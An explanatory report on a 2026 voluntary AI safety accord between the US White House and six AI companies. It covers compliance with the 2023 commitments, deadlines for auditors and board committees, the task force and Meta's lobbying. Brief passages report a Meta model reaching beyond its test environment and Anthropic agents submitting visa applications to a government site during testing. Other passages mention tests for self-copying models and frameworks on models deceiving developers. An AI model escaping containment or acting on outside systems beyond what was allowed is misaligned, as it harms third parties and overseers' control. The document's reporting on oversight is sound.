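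Musk answered the charge of self-policing by saying that the companies would be grading each other's homework. The accord does not really provide for this, since each company works with its own auditor and no company has to let another inspect its models. The closest provision is for regular meetings, where the companies could compare results if they chose to. Rivals would be knowledgeable examiners with a motive to find mistakes, but knowing that they would be examined in turn might make them lenient.

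Alex Pascal, executive director of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, made the broadest objection. He told AP that only strong legal liability, regulation and a change in the "race dynamics" among developers could reduce the risks. The accord does not address the speed of development, so a company that stops to fix a dangerous model still falls behind one that carries on. All six companies have taken on the same duties, but they would share the burden of such delays only if those duties were equally demanding everywhere, and without common standards they are not.

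Some academics were hostile to the accord, but Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought it was meant to balance regulation with the freedom to innovate. He pointed out that innovation can also make models safer.

Zuckerberg defended the accord as a start and called it a "significant positive step" in a post on X. Amodei also called it "a start", according to Basu, but they almost certainly meant different things, since Amodei had asked for a federal agency that could block dangerous models and Zuckerberg had opposed even an industry-funded body. Sacks wrote as if the work was finished, saying the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership.

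Trump told reporters that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" and that he would soon name someone to oversee the agreement. Neither the committee nor the overseer appears in the promises the companies signed, and Trump did not explain that day who would sit on the committee or whether anyone would have to obey it.

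## How companies kept the White House commitments of 2023

Critics of the accord doubted that companies would keep promises nobody can enforce. Some evidence comes from a similar pledge that five of the six signers had made before. On 21 July 2023, Meta and six other companies made eight voluntary commitments on AI to President Joe Biden's White House, and researchers later checked how many the companies had visibly kept.

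Besides Meta, the first companies to sign were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. xAI never signed.

Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, represented the company at the White House rather than Zuckerberg, while Anthropic sent Amodei and OpenAI sent Brockman, as Yao (2023) reported in *White House, Tech Leaders Agree on Safe AI Practices*. Two months earlier, Biden had met the chief executives of four companies "at the forefront of AI innovation", not including Meta, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

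### The eight promises

*Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the official White House text, was fairly specific in places. Companies would have both their own staff and independent experts attack major new models to find dangerous behaviour, a practice known as red-teaming. The testers would check whether a model could help people make weapons or break into computers, and whether it could copy itself. Companies would publish a report on every significant new model, including its safety tests and limitations. They would protect unreleased model weights from hackers and disloyal employees, since a thief could use the weights to run the model. They would also reward outsiders who reported flaws.

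The other four promises were looser. Companies agreed to share information about risks with each other and with governments, help users recognise AI-generated images and sound, study AI's risks to society, and use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

The promises about particular models covered only models more powerful than those already released, such as OpenAI's GPT-4. Read literally, they allowed a company slightly behind the leaders to release one model after another without testing any of them. The September 2023 version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, instead covered any model more powerful than the company's own best one. It also added qualifications. For example, testers had to consider the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case".

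### Biden's order and its revocation

Biden's officials called the promises a first step towards "binding obligations", and on 30 October 2023 Biden issued an executive order that built on the promises. By July 2024, federal agencies had completed every task the order required within 270 days, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024). They had drafted guidelines to help developers prevent misuse of their models, expanded the Energy Department's facilities for testing AI, and hired more than 200 specialists.

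Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, along with 77 other actions of the Biden administration. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) includes his letter informing House Speaker Johnson of the revocation. Trump also told two policy councils to review what agencies had done under the revoked orders and undo or change it where appropriate.

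He did not change the companies' commitments. The signers had said these would last until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" came into force, and Congress had passed no such law by the time of the accord. Unless recent state laws count, Meta, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia are arguably still bound by everything they promised in 2023, including publishing reports on new models.

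### The 2025 compliance study

The most thorough check on the commitments is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025). They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, two to seven for each commitment, using wording from the official text. They then scored all 16 companies on every indicator.

A company earned a point only if its own publications showed it had done what the indicator described. The researchers used documents published by 31 December 2024, such as technical reports, policies and model cards (short documents describing a model's abilities, limits and tests). They ignored leaks and press reports. They read the main documents first, then used an AI search engine to find any they had missed. For indicators about a particular model, they assessed the company's flagship model.

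Two of the four researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 75.6% of them, and the whole group settled the rest. The two disagreed largely because the commitments were vaguely worded. If two careful readers with the same documents differ on a quarter of the items, a company can easily believe it has kept a promise that others think it has broken.

The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83.3%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest, with 13.3%. The table shows the average for each commitment and the results for the five companies that later signed the accord.

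| Commitment | All 16 | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling AI-generated images and sound | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Public reports on models | 64% | 71% | 100% | 86% | 71% | 86% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | 75% | 50% | 100% | 75% | 25% |
| Sharing information on risks | 53% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 75% | 25% |
| Red-teaming | 35% | 100% | 100% | 67% | 67% | 67% |
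| AI for society's greatest challenges | 35% | 67% | 0% | 67% | 67% | 33% |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 34% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Security of model weights | 23% | 67% | 67% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| **All 30 indicators** | **53%** | **83%** | **80%** | **77%** | **67%** | **50%** |

The high score for labelling is misleading, because companies whose models produce no images or sound got full marks automatically. But the eight companies whose models do produce them still averaged 83.9%, higher than the average for any other commitment.

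Companies scored lowest on the commitment to protect model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average score as 17% in their summary and 22.9% in their results. The figures differ only because Palantir gets no points in one count and full marks in the other. In both counts, at least ten companies had published nothing that earned them a point.

Meta met 20 of the 30 indicators, tying with Amazon for fifth place. It had used internal and external testers, though the researchers found no evidence that these testers had checked whether its models could copy themselves. Its model card for Llama 3.3 described how Meta had tested the model against attacks but left out the results. Meta had said it intended to set up a programme to detect insider threats to its model weights, but the researchers found no evidence that it had done so.

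### What a low score means

Only the commitment on public reports required companies to publish anything about their conduct. A company that protected its weights well but said nothing about it would score zero, the same as one that did nothing. Meta's 0% therefore reflects a lack of public evidence and does not show that it broke its promise. Secrecy is also easiest to justify for weight security, since details of a security system can help a thief. Still, other companies disclosed something, so Meta could probably have described its precautions in general terms. Meta may have cared less about theft than OpenAI did, because it gave away the weights of its Llama models once they were finished.

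The scores can also be too generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Every company got the point for reporting what its models can do, but companies already have a reason to publish this because it advertises their products.

It is also unclear how much the commitments changed companies' behavior. The first seven signers averaged 69.0%, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 44.6%. Both groups had at least 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better. If so, some of the high scores reflect what those companies would have done anyway.

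The study is therefore a good measure of how many promises the public could confirm the companies had kept, though not of how many they actually kept. The public could confirm about half, which is disappointing for a pledge meant to earn its trust.

### Promises made after 2023

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Meta, made stronger promises, and others joined later. They agreed to define what level of risk they considered intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. They also had to publish a safety framework setting out these limits before the next summit, in France in early 2025, according to the law firm Freshfields.

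Eight of the 20 signatories had still not published a framework by November 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). In early 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* already listed the leading American developers: Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, whose framework was still a draft.

The frameworks varied in quality. According to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, rated them and concluded that companies had fallen short of their Seoul promises. But the group credited OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, among others, with addressing serious dangers such as biological weapons and models that deceive their developers.

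A good framework also doesn't guarantee good conduct. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies' frameworks on how they identify, analyse and treat risks and on how they govern the process. Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others checked it for consistency. They took more than 100 pages of promises at face value, and warned that this could overrate a company that writes a good framework but doesn't follow it well.

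The researchers' example was xAI, which released its Grok 4 model without a model card although its framework promised to share evaluation results. This is stronger evidence than a low score in the 2023 study, because xAI broke its own promise to publish. The researchers hoped that a California law with fines of up to $1 million per violation would bring companies' practice closer to their documents.

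### How the two pledges compare

The 2023 commitments covered the models and what the public should know about them, while the accord mostly covers who checks each company's controls, inside and outside the company.

| | Commitments of 2023 | Accord of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Three pages | One page |
| Tests before release | By staff and independent experts, for major new models in scope | Not required |
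| Outside check on the company's controls | None | An auditor or evaluator |
| Board's role | None stated | An independent committee receives reports |
| Publication | A report on each significant new model in scope | None required |
| Security of model weights | Limits on access and detection of insider threats | No specific promise |

The accord is stronger than the 2023 commitments on outside checking but weaker on publication. The 2023 text was also more specific about what to test for, although neither pledge defines how much testing is enough.

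Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments be precise, suited to each company's business, and publicly verifiable. The accord does badly on all three. For example, it makes the same demands of Nvidia, a chipmaker, as of OpenAI.

The accord also repeats some of the vague language of 2023. Companies then promised to empower their "trust and safety teams", and under the accord each company will "empower" a team to check its controls. Only Google and Inflection could show that they had given a trust and safety team real authority or resources. Four of the five accord signers in the study had no public evidence of keeping this promise, the most similar one they had made before. They may have had powerful teams and not described them, but outsiders could not tell, and they will have the same problem under the accord.

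Two of the accord's promises, an outside auditor and a board committee, are easier to check than most of the 2023 commitments because a company either has them or doesn't. If companies announced them, a future study could score both quickly, but it would be much harder to find out whether either had made a model safer.

The average of 53% is a poor predictor of how well companies will keep the accord. It includes many firms that did not sign the accord, and the five that did averaged 71%. That figure excludes xAI, whose record with Grok 4 is not encouraging. The percentages also measure disclosure, which the accord mostly does not cover.

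The auditors are the main reason to expect better results this time. They can see things a company would be unwise to publish, such as how it protects its weights, so a company could no longer hide a failure just by not disclosing it. All five signers in the study had already let outsiders test their models, which suggests that they will accept some external scrutiny. But those outsiders were looking for faults in a model, and companies may be less willing to accept auditors who find fault with the company itself. The study has no evidence about board committees, because the 2023 commitments did not include them.

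The political setting has also changed, probably for the worse. The researchers stopped collecting evidence three weeks before Trump revoked Biden's order. Before that, companies faced a government that had said it wanted binding rules, and keeping their promises might have helped them argue for lighter ones. The accord's signers have less to fear from Trump, although state laws and the new Congress may put some of the same pressure on them.

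The companies could easily publish the missing information. Wang and colleagues suggested that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, explaining what they did to meet each part and what they changed because of it. For the accord, that would be the end of March 2027. Anthropic already has a web page that matches its earlier commitments to its actions, and the other five companies could do the same without amending the accord.

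## Carrying out the accord, October to December 2026

The six companies signed the accord without agreeing on any dates. They settled the first dates nine weeks later, on 3 December, at a meeting with the AI task force that Trump had created in October. Semafor reported them that day, citing an administration official. According to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026), the White House published them in a statement on X that evening.

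### The December deadlines

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Commitment |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Commitment |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls | Commitment |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Commitment |
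| 31 January 2027 | Hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | Aim |

All five remain voluntary, so "commitment" here means only that the companies promised something without qualification. The companies set only a target for their board committees. In the White House's wording, quoted by CNA, each company "will aim to have an independent committee of its board meet" by the end of January, so a company whose committee first met in March would have missed the target without breaking a promise. Some coverage missed this distinction. IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese report based on Semafor's, said the companies had promised to set up the committees by that date.

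The board meeting got the weakest wording, which is odd because it should be one of the easier things to arrange. Perhaps some companies had not yet chosen the directors.

Most of the firm dates are for starting work. There is no deadline for auditors to finish, as Stan pointed out, so a company can hire one on 31 December and wait a year for the first report. The order of the steps is also awkward, because auditors could begin a month before the minimum standards exist, with only the company's own plan to check against. A board committee could also review compliance before any auditor has findings. A company could use January to get its auditor's comments on the draft standards, but the auditor would later be checking compliance with rules it had helped write.

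The controls are to monitor models' alignment "around critical areas", a phrase the officials and companies have not fully defined, according to IT之家. TNOnline's Brazilian report *Gigantes de IA definem prazos para implementar acordo de segurança* gives cybersecurity and biosecurity as examples. Until there is a definition, two companies could monitor quite different things and both meet the deadline.

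Companies have to announce only their plan for controls and could do everything else on the list in private. *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes Semafor's view that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement". That seems right, though the effect is modest. From 1 January, "we are working on it" will no longer be a good answer if a reporter asks Meta who its auditor is, though Meta could still decline to reply.

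Besides the accord, the meeting covered recent discoveries by AI companies that bear on the security of widely used encryption. Both sides repeated the government's view that these discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

### Who sits on the task force

Trump announced the task force on 4 October and called it the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The three vice chairs are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; Scott Kupor, who runs the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency; and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law. All four report to Trump and Wiles, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

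Clayton used to chair the SEC, the agency that would have supervised the FINRA-style body. He is more open to regulation than Trump. In an interview with The Wall Street Journal, he cited finance as an example because regulators there had developed risk models with the industry. He also said the group would look at existing law and consider what Congress could do, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*.

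Sacks is not among the leaders, but Clayton said he would lead a study of AI risk. The task force commissioned the study at its first official meeting, on 15 October, from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which Sacks co-chairs. Gold reported that it will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability".

Zuckerberg and Huang are members of the same council. The American Bazaar lists them among 13 industry appointees, along with Google's co-founder Sergey Brin and AMD's Lisa Su, and does not name Amodei or Altman as appointees. The government has therefore asked a council that includes two of the accord's signers, one of whom produced the accord's first draft, to assess how well companies control their models. Members can presumably comment on drafts of the report, though neither man will necessarily write any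 of it, and an advisory council on technology is bound to include people from the industry.

### What the task force can do

Trump's announcement gave the group no stated authority and no role in enforcing the accord. The October meeting partly filled these gaps. Clayton and Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, took charge of a working group on carrying out the accord, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. Michael leads a committee on reporting and response, Kupor one on critical infrastructure, and Ferguson one on law enforcement and responsibility.

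The accord does not designate a federal agency to supervise compliance, as National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out. The working group is the closest to a supervisor, but it has no publicly known power to inspect or punish companies. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at the October meeting, according to the White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

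The task force's leaders have powers in their other jobs. Clayton said that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing, and Ferguson runs the FTC. A company that ignored the task force would break no rule, but it would annoy the head of an agency that can investigate it, which gives the companies a reason to cooperate. The pressure is also unpredictable, because nobody has written down what the officials may ask for.

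Between May and August, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. Clayton said officials immediately told Anthropic to help the affected organisations patch their systems and to prevent it from happening again. In *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, Stan (2026) reports that the task force's leaders warned all AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", inadequate fixes or a failure to take responsibility.

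The accord does not require companies to notify the government of anything, so the officials were already demanding more than the companies had agreed to. Michael's committee is developing a system for companies to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its restrictions). MeriTalk reports that the task force is considering whether to make reporting mandatory. Mandatory reporting would be a bigger change than any of the December deadlines, because the government would learn about incidents that a company would rather keep quiet.

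The task force may end before the accord is fully carried out. If its 120-day term runs from the October meeting, it ends on 12 February 2027, twelve days after the last deadline and probably before the first audits are complete. Trump could extend the term or give the work to another office.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The six companies agreed to coordinate their work through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and stressed the importance of developing standards for auditing their internal controls, according to TNOnline. They had already committed in the accord to regular meetings on standards, but had not named a place or an organiser.

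Axios' *New group to represent AI "frontier model" pioneers* (2023) reported the forum's launch in July 2023, five days after the first companies made their commitments to Biden. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it, and Meta and Amazon joined the next year. Microsoft and Amazon, which either declined to sign the accord or were never asked to, may therefore help to write the standards for it. That could be useful, since both supply AI models to many businesses and might adopt standards they had helped to write. Nvidia and xAI signed the accord but were not founders of the forum.

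Using an existing organisation saves time, and the companies have less than two months to agree on minimum standards. Common audit standards would also fix one of the accord's main weaknesses, which is that each auditor judges a company by that company's own intentions. But the January deadline is for "minimum internal standards", which suggests that each company may still adopt its own standards.

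More seriously, the companies under audit will develop the rules for the audits. The forum has taken on a small part of the job that Hassabis wanted to give his standards body, but it has no board with independent experts and no federal agency above it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which Zuckerberg, Huang and Musk feared would dominate the FINRA-style body, all helped found the forum. The same objection ought to apply to the forum, but it cannot keep anyone's model off the market.

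### What each company has done

None of the deadlines had arrived by early December, so a company without an auditor was not late. Published accounts of the White House statement do not name an auditor for any of the six companies. Most of what is known about the companies concerns arrangements for outside testing, some of which predate the accord.

On 3 December, Meta agreed to the same dates as the others. It had published a safety framework by early 2025, so it already had a basis for its internal controls. Those controls had not prevented a model from reaching beyond its test environment, an incident that Meta disclosed before the signing, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Meta had also used outside testers for its Llama models, but in May 2026 it was not among the companies with agreements to give the Commerce Department's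 testing centre early access to their models. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* listed those companies as Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, the last two of which had renegotiated agreements dating from 2024.

An outside auditor with access to Meta's controls might therefore be a bigger change for Meta than for some of its rivals. The board committee will also be a harder test at Meta, because Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes. He could make his own pledge much more credible, with little sacrifice, by having Meta name its auditor and publish the terms of the audit.

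Google's agreement with the Commerce Department gives it some outside scrutiny, but the accord requires a different kind. By May the centre had completed more than 40 assessments, looking for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. An auditor under the accord would have to check whether Google's own monitoring works.

xAI made the same agreement as Google in May. The White House listed its parent company, SpaceX, at the December meeting, which suggests that SpaceX has taken on the commitments and that its board will provide the committee.

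In July, days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance with 36 other organisations, including SpaceX and Microsoft. The members build and share open-source security tools, as Raj reported in *Nvidia forms 37-member AI safety alliance with Microsoft, SpaceX, Palantir*. Better tools may help the victims of an attack, but the alliance does not audit its members' models or controls and would not satisfy any of the accord's four promises.

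OpenAI and Anthropic have announced more. In mid-November OpenAI said in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) that it had agreements with the outside groups METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope. The groups publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Anthropic had announced a closer arrangement on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees have access similar to that of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. The company compared the METR staff to resident bank examiners, the government inspectors who work inside large banks. The comparison is a little generous, because METR is at Anthropic by agreement,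 while a bank cannot make its examiners leave.

Both companies let outsiders publish reports, which the accord does not require, but the companies' rights to redact or delay those reports still matter. A redaction can remove the one example that would show readers how serious a problem is, and a delay can hold a report until after a model's release. The effect depends largely on how often the companies use these rights, and a good assessor would at least tell readers when something was missing. METR's presence at both companies should help it compare their controls but will not satisfy Sacks, who had already complained about METR's ties to Anthropic.

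### Did the accord lead to these arrangements?

Anthropic's decision to give six outsiders access probably came from its own plans rather than from the accord. Amodei had called for permanent evaluators inside the companies in his essay of 12 September, more than two weeks before the signing, and arranging that much access takes time. The accord's influence on OpenAI is less clear. It may have hurried OpenAI's announcement, which came less than two months later, but the July break-in had already given the company a strong reason to invite outsiders in. The agreements with the Commerce Department all came before the accord.

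It is also unclear whether METR and the other groups count as the auditors that the companies promised. They might, because the accord allows an "auditor or evaluator". But in December OpenAI and Anthropic agreed, like the other companies, to hire an external auditor by the end of the year, perhaps because the White House wanted one date for everyone. If the two companies can count their existing assessors, they met that deadline before they agreed to it, and the accord will have changed little for them in this respect. New auditors at Meta, Nvidia, Google and SpaceX would be the clearest evidence of the accord's effect.

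### Warner's bill and Cruz's alternative

On the day of the signing, Cruz blocked Senator Warner's bill for an AI Safety Board by objecting to Warner's request for unanimous consent. The accord did not cause this, because his objections concerned the bill itself and its failure to address state laws. He could have raised them without any pledge from the companies, and Trump did not post the text of the accord until late that night. Even if Cruz had not objected, the House could not have voted on the bill until after the midterms because it had left Washington.

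The accord also does not replace the bill in substance, because the companies did not promise the enforceable standards, early government access or incident reports that Warner wanted to require. The task force has come closest to the bill's requirements, as it was considering mandatory incident reports less than three weeks after Cruz objected.

Cruz was working on legislation of his own, and before the elections he was still negotiating with Thune and Klobuchar over the bill that would let the government block unsafe models. Republicans probably did not consider the accord sufficient, since they spent the following weeks on a much stricter measure. The accord may still have slowed legislation in the House, where Johnson could now cite it when Democrats demanded a vote. There is no direct evidence that it did, and Johnson had opposed quick legislation before the accord.

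### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The FTC began investigating AI companies in the summer, before the accord, and continued after it. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. The agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, as Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

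Signing the accord therefore did not protect either company from investigation. The two companies the FTC named had most clearly supported government oversight. Meta had also disclosed an incident and may be under investigation too, since the FTC said people at other AI companies had received similar demands for testimony.

The inquiry and the accord could reinforce each other. The FTC is using its existing power over unfair or deceptive practices, and the December statement gives it some precise public promises to compare with what companies do. If a company told customers in January that an external auditor was checking its models when it had not hired one, the FTC would have a fairly simple case. Acting against a company that hired a weak auditor, or that said nothing about having none, would be much harder.

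As a leader of the task force, Ferguson wants the companies to cooperate, but as chairman of the FTC he may have to act against them. He might go easier on a company that meets the deadlines, or use the inquiry to pressure a reluctant one into meeting them. Anthropic has said that the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how its models are designed.

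## Meta's interests and its influence in Washington

Meta suspended Trump from Facebook and Instagram in January 2021. Zuckerberg spent much of the time between Trump's re-election and August 2026 making Meta more agreeable to him. That month, Trump called Zuckerberg while considering a plan to regulate AI.

### How Meta repaired its relations with Trump

Zuckerberg had been unpopular in Washington for years. After the 2016 election, members of Congress questioned him about election interference, privacy and child safety, according to NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact With Trump* (2026). Trump's quarrel with Facebook lasted until he won the presidency again in November 2024.

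The partisan left-wing site Daily Kos' *Zuckerberg kisses up to Trump by tapping insider for cushy gig* mentions a $1 million donation to the inaugural fund, several trips to Trump's Florida home and a $25 million payout to settle Trump's lawsuit over his suspension. Meta also quickly ended its American fact-checking programme, cut back its diversity programmes and put Joel Kaplan, a Republican, in charge of global affairs. Zuckerberg may have wanted some of these changes anyway, but a Reuters report retold in Mediafax's *Fosta consilieră a lui Trump, Dina Powell McCormick, numită în fruntea Meta* also described a series of moves that brought the company closer to Trump.

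Zuckerberg's access soon seemed to get results. According to Daily Kos, he complained at a White House meeting about the taxes some countries put on digital services, and Trump then publicly threatened those countries with tariffs. Trump had disliked such taxes since his first term, so Zuckerberg's influence is as hard to measure here as it is with the August call.

Trump hosted a dinner for technology leaders on 4 September 2025 and seated Zuckerberg next to him. Zuckerberg said there that Meta would invest at least $600 billion in the United States through 2028, according to Axios' *Big Tech elite lavish praise on Trump at White House dinner*. Such promises could also help Trump, and the White House's *President Trump, Tech Leaders Unite to Power American AI Dominance* (2025) linked the growth in investment to his AI policy.

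The figure is very large even for Meta. The company planned capital spending of up to $72 billion in 2025 and expects $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026. If the pledge covered only capital spending from 2025 onwards, Meta would have to spend more than $190 billion a year in 2027 and 2028 to meet it. The pledge may also include other costs.

### Dina Powell McCormick

In January 2026 Meta made Dina Powell McCormick its president and vice chairman. She had been deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term and had worked at Goldman Sachs for 16 years. Her husband, Dave McCormick, is a Republican senator from Pennsylvania. Trump publicly congratulated her and told Zuckerberg he had made a great choice. *Meta names former Trump adviser Dina Powell McCormick as president* (2026), an Associated Press report in the San Mateo Daily Journal, describes the appointment as part of a wider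 effort to improve relations with Trump.

Much of her job concerns data centres. She co-leads the division in charge of Meta's AI infrastructure (Fortune, 2026), and Zuckerberg said she would focus on working with governments to build and finance it. *Die neuen Powerplayer bei Meta* (Rudl, 2026) describes a new group of Meta executives with excellent contacts in the Trump administration who are supposed to help get infrastructure projects through the political process.

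The title of the Wall Street Journal's December article on her, *She Brought Meta and Trump Together*, credits her with the reconciliation. That seems a little generous, because the inaugural donation, the settlement and the end of fact-checking all came before she joined Meta's board in April 2025. She probably strengthened a relationship that Zuckerberg had already restored. Her work on infrastructure explains Meta's access to officials better than it explains the August call, which Trump made directly to Zuckerberg.

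### Donations and lobbying

American companies must report to Congress what they spend on lobbying the federal government. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia each set a company record in the third quarter of 2026, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). The larger technology companies have spent more for years. UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026) gives Google's usual lobbying spending, and Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023) gives a 2023 figure for Meta.

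| Company | Federal lobbying in one quarter | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.1 million | Third quarter of 2023 |
| Google | More than $3 million | Regular recent level |
| Nvidia | $2.15 million | Third quarter of 2026 |
| Anthropic | $2.11 million | Third quarter of 2026 |
| OpenAI | $1.53 million | Third quarter of 2026 |

The comparison with Meta is rough because the figures come from different years and Nvidia uses a different accounting method from OpenAI and Anthropic. Still, Meta was spending more than twice as much in 2023 as any of the three spent in its record quarter. Meta also lobbies on privacy, competition, children's safety and other issues, so its total is a poor measure of its effort on AI rules.

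The three smaller spenders are catching up. Anthropic reported spending at least $50,000 on lobbying in the third quarter of 2023, about a fortieth of its latest figure. In the first half of 2026, it spent $3.53 million and OpenAI spent $2.22 million, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). The industry's main concerns included rules on releasing new models and publishing their parameters, both of which matter a great deal to Meta.

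Donations are harder to compare. Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife have given $25 million to Trump and his affiliated organisations, according to the Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. Huang has given money for the new White House ballroom, and Meta and other technology companies have made similar pledges, but the report gives no amounts for them.

Money does not explain very well who got their way. The Brockmans gave 25 times as much as the $1 million for the inaugural fund, yet Trump called off the May order that OpenAI supported. Anthropic and Nvidia spent almost the same on lobbying in the summer of 2026, but Trump was taking Huang's calls and had little good to say about Anthropic's leaders. Zuckerberg and Huang had the advantage of wanting what Trump already wanted. Lobbying may matter more in Congress, where companies must persuade many undecided members.

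Anthropic and OpenAI had both supported the government's review of new models, so Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, overstated the case when he told reporters that all the money was on the side of no regulation at all. In the third quarter, OpenAI lobbied on safety oversight and on antitrust protection for companies that share information. It could use that protection when the accord's signers meet to write common standards.

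### What a FINRA-style body would have meant for Meta

Zuckerberg's August essay *The Future is for Everyone* describes AI as probably the most competitive industry in history, in which even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable". A 30-day review would use up half of such a lead. But if every leading American developer had to wait just as long, Meta would not fall further behind OpenAI or Anthropic. It would mainly lose time against developers outside the system, especially the Chinese companies whose cheap open models compete directly with Meta's.

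His position was more flexible than the sentence about a month's delay suggests. He wrote that if American companies were more than a few months ahead, taking extra time on new risks might lead to safer solutions. He also proposed that companies lend the government technical staff to help protect critical systems. So he objected mostly to a fixed timetable for every release. A FINRA-style body with a review window of up to 30 days could perhaps have partly satisfied him by reviewing some models faster.

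Meta had another reason to worry because it trailed the leading AI companies. It had struggled to keep up after a sceptical reception for its Llama 4 model. In April 2026 it released Muse Spark, which its own tests showed to be competitive with the leading models on many tasks but not better across the board (Kahn, 2026). Version 1.1 followed in July, and Meta claimed that it surpassed earlier products from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (Weiss, 2026, *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark*). In August Griffin and Wagner still called OpenAI and Anthropic the clear leaders.

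Meta has spent billions of dollars trying to catch up with the leading AI developers. A coordinated slowdown, which Hassabis wanted his proposed body to be able to arrange, would tend to preserve the current ranking if it covered every frontier developer. Companies that are behind, like Meta, therefore have the most to lose from one.

Meta's policy on open models has changed several times. In 2024 Zuckerberg wrote that open source was necessary for a positive AI future, but he also said that a significant change in what AI could do might make open release unsafe (Fortune, 2025). Meta then kept Muse Spark closed. On 10 August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer, a family of open-weight models small enough to run on a laptop (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*). It also promised to release the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, Axios reported. By then Meta was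 selling access to its best models and giving away some others.

This mixture would have made a FINRA-style body awkward for Meta. Glimmer might well have fallen below the threshold for testing, but an open version of Muse Spark would be much more likely to meet it. Testing before release also matters more for open models, because a developer cannot take back weights people have already downloaded. A careful regulator might therefore have been strictest with the kind of release Zuckerberg wanted to make.

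An AFP report in Khaleej Times on Zuckerberg's essay noted that flexible rules for open models would give Meta an advantage over OpenAI and Anthropic. That advantage does not make his argument for such rules wrong. Fight for the Future (2026), which has campaigned against Meta's business model, called the essay self-serving but agreed that open-source AI protects people from concentrated power.

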